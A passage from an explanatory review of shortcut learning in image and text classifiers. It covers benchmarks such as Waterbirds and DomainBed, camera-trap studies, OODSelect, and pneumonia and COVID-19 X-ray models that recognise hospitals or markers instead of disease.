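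In other cases the core feature is missing from the last layer. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts. Retraining the whole network on copies of the pictures in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the animal gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, while retraining only the last layer on such copies gave 19.0%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful information in their later layers. They improved results on several data sets by fitting the final classifier to features from every layer.

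*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) also attributes more of the problem to the learned features. In its tests with coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell as the features depended more on colour and less on the digit. Its method trains a network to produce similar features for examples that share an answer but differ in the misleading attribute. This view is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, because a network's features can contain enough information to recognise a bird even if they mostly represent the background.

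### Modelling the picture instead of the label

All these methods train a *discriminative* classifier, which learns the probability of each label given the picture. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reversed the direction. A *generative classifier* learns how probable a picture is given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

```
P(label | picture)  ∝  P(picture | label) × P(label)
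```

For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise. To classify a bird, they add noise to its image and have the model estimate that noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". They repeat this with many samples of noise and choose the label with the smaller average error. For text, they put a marker for each label in front of the passage and choose the label that makes the passage most probable under a language model.

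A discriminative classifier learns the core feature more slowly once it has learned a shortcut, as in the exclusive-or task. A generative classifier should avoid this problem because it has to account for everything in the picture, including the bird. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on toxic comment recognition. The training signal from the majority examples soon shrank almost to nothing in the discriminative model, but in the generative model it stayed about as strong as the signal from the minority examples and grew slightly.

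They also ruled out the idea that learning to predict text simply produces better features. When they added text prediction to a discriminative model of the same size, its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%, while the generative classifier reached 61.4%.

A model that learns both features may still follow the shortcut. Li and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the core feature is +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. Their generative method described each class by a bell curve. With unlimited data, a typical core feature then contributes 2/σ² to the log-odds, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the shortcut contributes about 4.4. If σ is 0.15, the core feature contributes 89 and almost always outweighs the shortcut. If σ is 0.6, it typically contributes only 5.6, and the shortcut outweighs it in 37% of the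 examples where the two conflict. In their simulations with σ at 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

On five standard benchmarks, the generative classifier had the best accuracy under shift. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for the tissue slides, where it gives accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best other discriminative method | Generative classifier |
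|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The discriminative models' scores on Waterbirds are far lower than in the other studies because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and used no group labels, even for choosing settings. Their version of deep feature reweighting could therefore balance the data only by label, not by group. These conditions are fair when the shortcut is unknown, but someone with a pretrained network and a small group-balanced sample can do better than 79.4%.

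The generative classifier also did better on familiar data in three of the five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, where it scored 96.8% compared with 88.8% for ordinary training. On toxic comments it did much worse, scoring 79.8% compared with 90.6%. Classifying one picture takes many runs of the network for every possible label, and Li and colleagues say this currently requires too much computation to be practical.

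### What someone has to know beforehand

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training data, only for the validation data, or not at all. To label the groups, someone must already have noticed the misleading feature. Alavi notes that, as with the tank photographs, the training data alone generally cannot show which features are shortcuts.

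However, the labels do not have to be exact. In one test on the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as wearing glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

A more serious limit is that these methods need examples of the rare combinations. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training data contained no birds on the wrong background. Deep feature reweighting can work without such pictures in the main training data, but it needs them in the balanced sample.

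Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to test this situation because they considered Waterbirds nearly solved. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and tested models on each breed in places where it had never appeared in training. In the hardest version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds in the test. No method they tried exceeded 70% accuracy on this version. With a small network, group DRO scored 52.8% and ordinary training 47.0%.

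Another approach changes the features before the main training begins. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a form of pre-training that makes a network's features less sensitive to backgrounds, though someone still has to know beforehand that the background is the problem. With this pre-training, worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird was on its usual background.

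### Several shortcuts at once

Real pictures often contain more than one shortcut, and suppressing one can make a model do worse on examples where another misleads it. Researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole effect*. Alavi explains it by assuming that each feature has a fixed strength and adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. The model is correct if the total is positive.

Suppose the bird has a strength of 3, the background 4, and a watermark 2, and the bird always points the right way.

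| What misleads | Model uses both shortcuts | Watermark suppressed | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| background only | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| watermark only | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| both | −3 | −1 | 1 |

When only the background misleads, the bird and the watermark together outweigh it. If the watermark is suppressed, the model starts to get those pictures wrong. But the worst total still improves, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this kind of model suppressing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. It isn't always necessary to suppress every shortcut. Here, once the background is suppressed, the bird outweighs the watermark in every group.

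Alavi confirmed the pattern on watermarked Waterbirds pictures by training on copies with altered backgrounds or watermarks. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 85.8% after suppressing the watermark, 93.4% after suppressing the background, and 98.2% after suppressing both. But suppressing only one feature lowered accuracy on pictures where the other alone misled. Accuracy on those pictures fell from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the background was suppressed, and from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the watermark was.

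The effect also occurs with Just Train Twice. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object act as shortcuts, the method removed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the one due to the object to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. Measuring only the background gap would have missed the side effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a related criticism of common tests, which check whether a model avoids a known shortcut but not whether it now uses the right features.

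Altering pictures carries the risk of faulty edits. When 5% of the altered copies showed the wrong kind of bird under the old label, the score for suppressing the background fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. On the standard Waterbirds data, Alavi's method reached 94.0% with exact background swaps from a hand-made list, but 80.0% when generative models proposed and made the edits, mainly because many of them failed to change the background.

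### Which benchmark to trust

The best method on Waterbirds may be a poor choice elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Deep feature reweighting was the best on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by their surroundings. Across the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

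Bell and colleagues propose that a useful benchmark should pass three tests. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst group:

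```
K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model) ]
```

A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. *K* is 2.39 for the celebrity photographs and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting makes the predictions worse. The difference may arise because NICO++ is hard for some other reason. One benchmark, built from the original pictures in Xiao and colleagues' nine categories, failed all three tests.

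For a new data set, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K* and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This approach was best or tied for best in five of eight trials, but the gains were small. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 84.8% for the method with the best average across all benchmarks. On one data set, it lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. Calculating *K* also requires group labels. Group DRO and simple rebalancing were among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks.

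Bell and colleagues also applied the measure to Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image models do worse on the photographs from outside Western countries. The dataset's *K* was low, so methods that target spurious correlations may do little to close that gap.

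## Camera traps: do real tests expose reliance on background?

Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious each contain a misleading feature that was added deliberately. To test whether backgrounds also mislead models in unstaged photographs, researchers have used images from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph any animal that sets off a heat or motion sensor.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a test of a commercial image-labelling service on pictures of cows. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

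Beery and colleagues used camera traps to measure this kind of failure. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, close enough together that the same species appeared throughout. They trained a network on ten of the sites, used another to decide when to stop training, and tested the network on the remaining nine. They also tested it on photographs from the ten training sites, taken on different days from the training photographs.

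| Error rate | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photographs cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites. Cropping the images removes most of the background, and it cut the gap in error between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. We would expect this if the network relied on backgrounds, but cropping also makes the animal larger, which helps at every site. The relative increase in error at new sites was larger with cropping, at 140% instead of 115%.

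The overall mix of species was similar at the two sets of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But each site had its own distinctive mix, so recognising the site could help a network predict the species. If one camera mostly photographs opossums, the rocks in front of it predict "opossum". However, the cameras also differed in lighting, angle and type of flash, and nobody swapped the backgrounds as Xiao and colleagues did with ImageNet. The study shows that the network did much worse in new places, but not how much of the loss was due to the background.

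### Ordinary training against the alternatives

If misleading features cause much of the loss in new places, methods designed to avoid them should do better there than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen algorithms, including ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed for the comparison from seven image datasets, one of which comes from the camera traps. For each dataset, they hid one environment, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

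No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Across four of the data sets, ordinary training averaged 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the best previously published method on each.

The second result is partly due to the network, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and some of the earlier researchers used a smaller one. The first result is harder to explain this way, because every algorithm had the same network and the same search over settings. Users can also make many of the special methods imitate ordinary training by setting the extra penalty to zero, so it is not surprising that these methods rarely did much worse.

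How settings were chosen mattered more than which algorithm was used. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden environment, ordinary training gained 2.3 points. Nobody could do this in a truly unfamiliar place, but the gain suggests that better ways of choosing among models might help more than another training method.

An average over seven data sets can also hide differences between them. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Coloured MNIST was the only one in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it probably changes only what the images look like. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of shift and reports that algorithms which do well on one have limitations on the other. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar reason why special methods do better on Waterbirds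 than on data like DomainBed's. Waterbirds has one simple misleading feature whose relationship to the label changes sharply, while the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and spread over many features.

### Accuracy on the line

A second argument for ordinary training comes from comparing models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data and plotted the two against each other.

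They stretched both axes by converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Unfamiliar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A second version of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
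| New camera traps, models already trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The camera traps in this table come from around the world, and the training data included no photographs from the test cameras. The fit is looser than for the other data, especially for models trained from scratch, which follow a separate line.

This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, its training time or the amount of data, the model moved along the line but not off it. If this always held, a developer could aim for the best in-distribution accuracy. Shortcuts should break the pattern, because a model that relies on them more gains accuracy on familiar data and loses it elsewhere.

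Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern. One was detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that were right about 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the differences. The pattern also weakened when they added certain kinds of artificial noise to images, and in a version of the camera-trap data that split the training and test photographs differently.

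Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this.

A straight line is also weaker evidence against shortcuts than it looks, because it depends only on how the models differ. If all the models rely on the background equally but some recognise animals better, they will all lose accuracy at a new site, and the better ones will still be more accurate than the rest.

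### When a test can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault. A test cannot reveal reliance on a spurious feature if that reliance still improves accuracy on the test data. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that in a useful test the misleading relationship must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

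The cows and camels example shows what "weak enough" means. The background rule beats the shape rule as long as more than 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground. If that share falls from 95% in the old places to 92% in a new one, the background rule still does better, although it ignores the animal completely.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They checked the leading data sets and found that most still show it, which they take as a sign that those data sets can't measure resistance to shortcuts. On this view, DomainBed's results are weak evidence about whether special methods would help against a harmful shift. Stanford HAI reports that they advise preferring tests without accuracy on the line and not averaging over data sets. They also suggest looking for events that disrupt ordinary relationships, such as a pandemic.

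The argument explains why ordinary training could do best on these tests and still fail badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show how common harmful shifts are. Keeping only the tests in which the usual pattern breaks would show which methods cope with such a break. But if most new camera sites resemble the 92% case, ordinary training is a sensible choice for most of them.

### Searching for the photographs where better models do worse

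The data sets that look harmless may still contain harmful cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, including Beery, developed a method called OODSelect to search for them in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). In a small invented example, three models have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar data, and each classifies six photographs from a new site.

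| Photograph | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong |

On all six photographs, the three models get two, three and four right, respectively, so the model that does best on familiar data also does best here. On photographs 5 and 6 alone, they get two, one and none right, respectively.

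OODSelect looks for such photographs as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on new examples from the training environments.
2. Record which examples from the unfamiliar environment each model gets right, as in the table above.
3. Choose how many examples to select, *S*.
4. Search for the *S* examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
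5. Check the selected examples with models that played no part in the search.

The fourth step can't try every selection, because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 photographs from the 6,122 in the camera-trap test. Instead, each photograph *j* gets a weight *s_j* between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

```
corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples)  +  λ · (S − Σ s_j)²
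```

The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 2,980 models on camera-trap photographs from three sites and tested them on photographs from a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy at the training sites and their accuracy at the fourth was 0.89 over all the test photographs, but −0.77 over 1,000 that a search selected, about 16% of the total. They also searched other data for the largest selection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

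| Unfamiliar data | Correlation, all examples | Largest selection | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, first hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tissue slides, second hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
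| Everyday photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions are the same with either correlation. That is true for the chest X-rays, where both correlations were −0.99 for a selection of 10,000, but not for the sketches and one of the hospitals. There the rank correlation is positive, so the negative figure beside it probably reflects a few unusual models. The camera-trap result for 1,000 photographs is also less certain than it first appears, because its rank correlation is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18.

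A large selection can contain many examples that mislead none of the models. In the small example, if all three models classified a seventh photograph correctly, we could add it to photographs 5 and 6 without changing the order of the models. The 77% figure therefore does not mean that better models did worse on three quarters of the individual X-rays.

### Would the search always find something?

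Salaudeen and colleagues say that a selection with a negative correlation need not exist. If better models did at least as well as worse ones on every photograph, they would also do at least as well on any selection. The search therefore depends on finding examples on which worse models do better, like photographs 5 and 6. It found few among the sketches, where the correlation was already back to zero for a selection of 750 out of 3,929.

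With thousands of photographs to choose from, though, some will fit the pattern by luck. The main safeguard is the method's last step. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose the best version of the search, then calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%, where a coincidence from the first group should not recur. Related networks might make the same mistakes for other reasons, so the researchers also ran tests in which the two groups came from different families of network. The negative correlations weakened but did not disappear.

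They also compared OODSelect with two simpler ways of choosing the same number of examples. For 1,000 camera-trap photographs, the correlations were as follows.

| How the photographs were chosen | Correlation |
|---|---|
| OODSelect | −0.77 |
| At random | 0.89 |
| Those that most models got wrong | −0.24 |

Random selections gave results similar to the full data, so a small sample alone does not produce the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the most misclassified images, to check whether OODSelect merely finds hard examples. They describe the correlations for these images as near zero, which is fair for the camera traps, given a standard error of 0.18. On chest X-rays, however, the correlation for the 7,500 most misclassified images was −0.44. The same number of images chosen by OODSelect gave −0.98, so difficulty may account for some of the effect there but not most of it.

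Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If someone has labelled a bobcat as a coyote, a better model is more likely to answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong. A selection of mislabelled photographs would therefore show a negative correlation even without any spurious feature. This objection applies especially to the chest X-rays, because the collections follow different annotation guidelines and a model that has learned one set well may score badly under another.

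The selected camera-trap photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the ones left out resembled the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. This suggests that the selection reflects lighting and visibility at least as much as background. Salaudeen and colleagues also used models that handle both images and text to describe the selections. The descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers did not find them reliable. For the X-rays, they compared medical records. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selection than in the full data, at 68% compared with 61%, while the share of patients with no finding was almost the same.

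Models that classify images from a written description, without training on these data sets, did not show the reversal. Their accuracy on familiar examples correlated with their accuracy on selected examples, at 0.84 for the camera traps and 0.94 for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not show the models are immune to shortcuts. Both sets of examples are familiar to these models if the public data were in their training material, and otherwise neither is familiar in the usual sense.

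### Setting up a new camera

Some researchers would say that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on average in new places. The model with the best average may well be the right one for counting all the animals at a site, but it may be the wrong one for surveying bobcats that come out at night, and a researcher could not tell this from the overall score.

People who know the task can also choose more specific remedies than the general algorithms in DomainBed. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) recommends randomising only the features of a place that are likely to mislead, such as the background, and keeping those that remain useful. It proves for linear regression that ordinary training is at high risk of failing in new places when places can vary in more independent ways than there are training places. Randomising the misleading features reduces the number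 of variations the model has to learn.

Biologists can also collect a little data at the new site. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, note that accuracy can collapse in a new region both because the backgrounds change and because unfamiliar species appear. Correcting for the background would not enable a model to identify a species missing from its training data. They propose using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a few labelled photographs from the region.

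## Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, as camera-trap sites differ in their scenery and animals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital system would work in another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

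The table gives each network's *AUC*, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
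| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from NIH or Mount Sinai alone each did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. They also scored slightly lower on Indiana's X-rays than on those from their own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the drops there could be due to chance.

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, far above its score at either hospital separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

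A network can easily tell which hospital an X-ray comes from. One that the researchers trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

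### How prevalence makes the hospital informative

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have a disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients, one per patient, and 100 of the 2,000 patients have pneumonia. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 16% of the others. The table shows the probability of pneumonia for each kind of X-ray, depending on how the 100 cases are divided between the hospitals.

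| X-ray | 50 cases at A, 50 at B | 90 at A, 10 at B | 99 at A, 1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shadow | 20.8% | 33.1% | 35.5% |
| A, clear | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| B, shadow | 20.8% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| B, clear | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

When pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, only the shadow matters. In the last column, the hospital matters more than the shadow, so a patient at A with clear lungs is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient at B with a shadow.

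These probabilities are correct for A and B, so ordinary training rewards a network for learning them. Using them doesn't change the ranking of patients within each hospital, because it multiplies everyone's odds there by the same factor. This fits the finding that the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai did about as well at each hospital as the network trained there alone. The probabilities become misleading at a third hospital, where some X-rays may look like A's and others like B's for reasons unrelated to pneumonia.

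To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
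| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on unequal prevalence scored higher than the balanced network at the two familiar systems and lower in Indiana. The evidence for the Indiana result is weaker, because the balanced network's 95% confidence interval there (0.645 to 0.819) includes three of the four lower scores and nearly includes the fourth.

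Pooling data from unequal hospitals can help. In the first experiment, the network trained on both systems had the highest AUC in Indiana, although it did much worse there than its score on the pooled X-rays suggested.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

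### COVID-19 and its two sources

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what the networks learned. The positive examples were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. The negative examples came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays.

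As in the tank story, the two features always occurred together. Every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative X-ray from the other, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), and says that techniques for reducing weaker correlations don't work here. A method that removed all information about the source would also remove everything that distinguished the sick from the healthy.

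The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected training on the Spanish data to work better, since its positive and negative X-rays came from one region. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and these networks also did much worse on outside data. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

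Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then edited X-rays to check whether these features mattered. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

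The networks could also learn real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a program to redraw negative X-rays so they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the picture.

Testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside data too, and the difference in patients' positions was similar in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but although they showed that these shortcuts could carry over to outside data, they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from them.

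The best remedy is to collect different data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative X-rays. Who assembles the data may also matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

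### Age, scanners and chest drains

The style of an X-ray marker is clearly a bad basis for diagnosing COVID-19, but a patient's age is harder to judge. DeGrave told the Allen School that a network might detect that a patient is elderly and raise the probability of COVID-19 because the disease was more common among older people. DeGrave considered this shortcut "not wrong per se", but thought that doctors wouldn't expect it or know that the network was using it.

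Whether age helps predict the disease at a new hospital depends on why it did at the old one. The relationship should mostly hold if older people are more susceptible, but it won't if the healthy patients in the training data were younger only because they came from a different clinic.

The type of scanner can also indicate how ill a patient is. At Mount Sinai, most X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia. It would then predict pneumonia too often at a hospital that used portable scanners for everyone.

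Even if the relationship holds, using it may not help the doctor, who already knows where the patient is. Mount Sinai's figures for portable X-rays imply that the odds of pneumonia were 1.43 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. If the network's score already includes this factor and the doctor allows for it again, the odds are multiplied by about 2.04 instead of 1.43. A network that works alone could reasonably use the patient's location, but one that advises a doctor might do better to leave it out, or at least disclose that it uses it.

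The model that Stanford HAI described recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs already have drains. A network that only recognises drains will find those 80 patients and miss the 20 who still need a diagnosis. It may also find 80% at another hospital, because doctors use drains there too. Patients have no drains before treatment, so testers need to measure accuracy separately for untreated patients. Zech and colleagues raised this concern but did not test for it.

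### Do special training methods help?

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with seven methods for *domain generalisation*, including invariant risk minimisation and group DRO. These methods aim to make networks work in environments they haven't seen. The researchers trained networks on two American X-ray collections, used a third collection to compare ways of choosing settings, and tested the networks on a Spanish collection.

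In recognising eight conditions, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.862, and no other method exceeded 0.857. A network trained on the Spanish data reached 0.894, so there was room for improvement. For pneumonia alone, one method scored 0.756 compared with 0.718 for ordinary training, but the results varied too much between runs to show clearly that it was better.

In another experiment, a model used records from American intensive care units to predict which patients would die in hospital. The researchers added an artificial shortcut to the records, an extra feature that copied the answer with some errors. In the region used for testing, the copy was wrong 90% of the time.

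| How often the copy was right in the three training regions | Ordinary training | Best special method |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The special methods had a clear advantage only with the strongest shortcut, and even then the best of them did worse than guessing. Without the extra feature, ordinary training scored 0.879. Choosing settings using data from another region, where the copy was right half the time, helped much more than changing the method. With the strongest shortcut, it raised the score for ordinary training from 0.305 to 0.678, and the score for the best special method to 0.733.

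In another test, Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that far more men than women died in the training regions, while the reverse was true in the test region. Adding each patient's sex to the model's inputs lowered the AUC of ordinary training from 0.766 to 0.652. The special methods also did worse with this input. Someone who knew that the relationship would reverse could have left sex out, but the training methods did not learn from the data to ignore it.

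### Models that read both images and text

Doctors and patients can now show a medical image to a large multimodal model, which accepts images and text and answers in words. Such models have learned from much more varied data than a network trained at one hospital, but they may still use shortcuts. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, developed a way to search for them without naming a suspect in advance. It works as follows:

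1. A second model scores how well each of about 20,000 words describes each image in a collection.
2. For each word, the method finds a direction in the multimodal model's internal activity that goes with a high score.
3. It calculates how much a small change in that direction would affect the answer.

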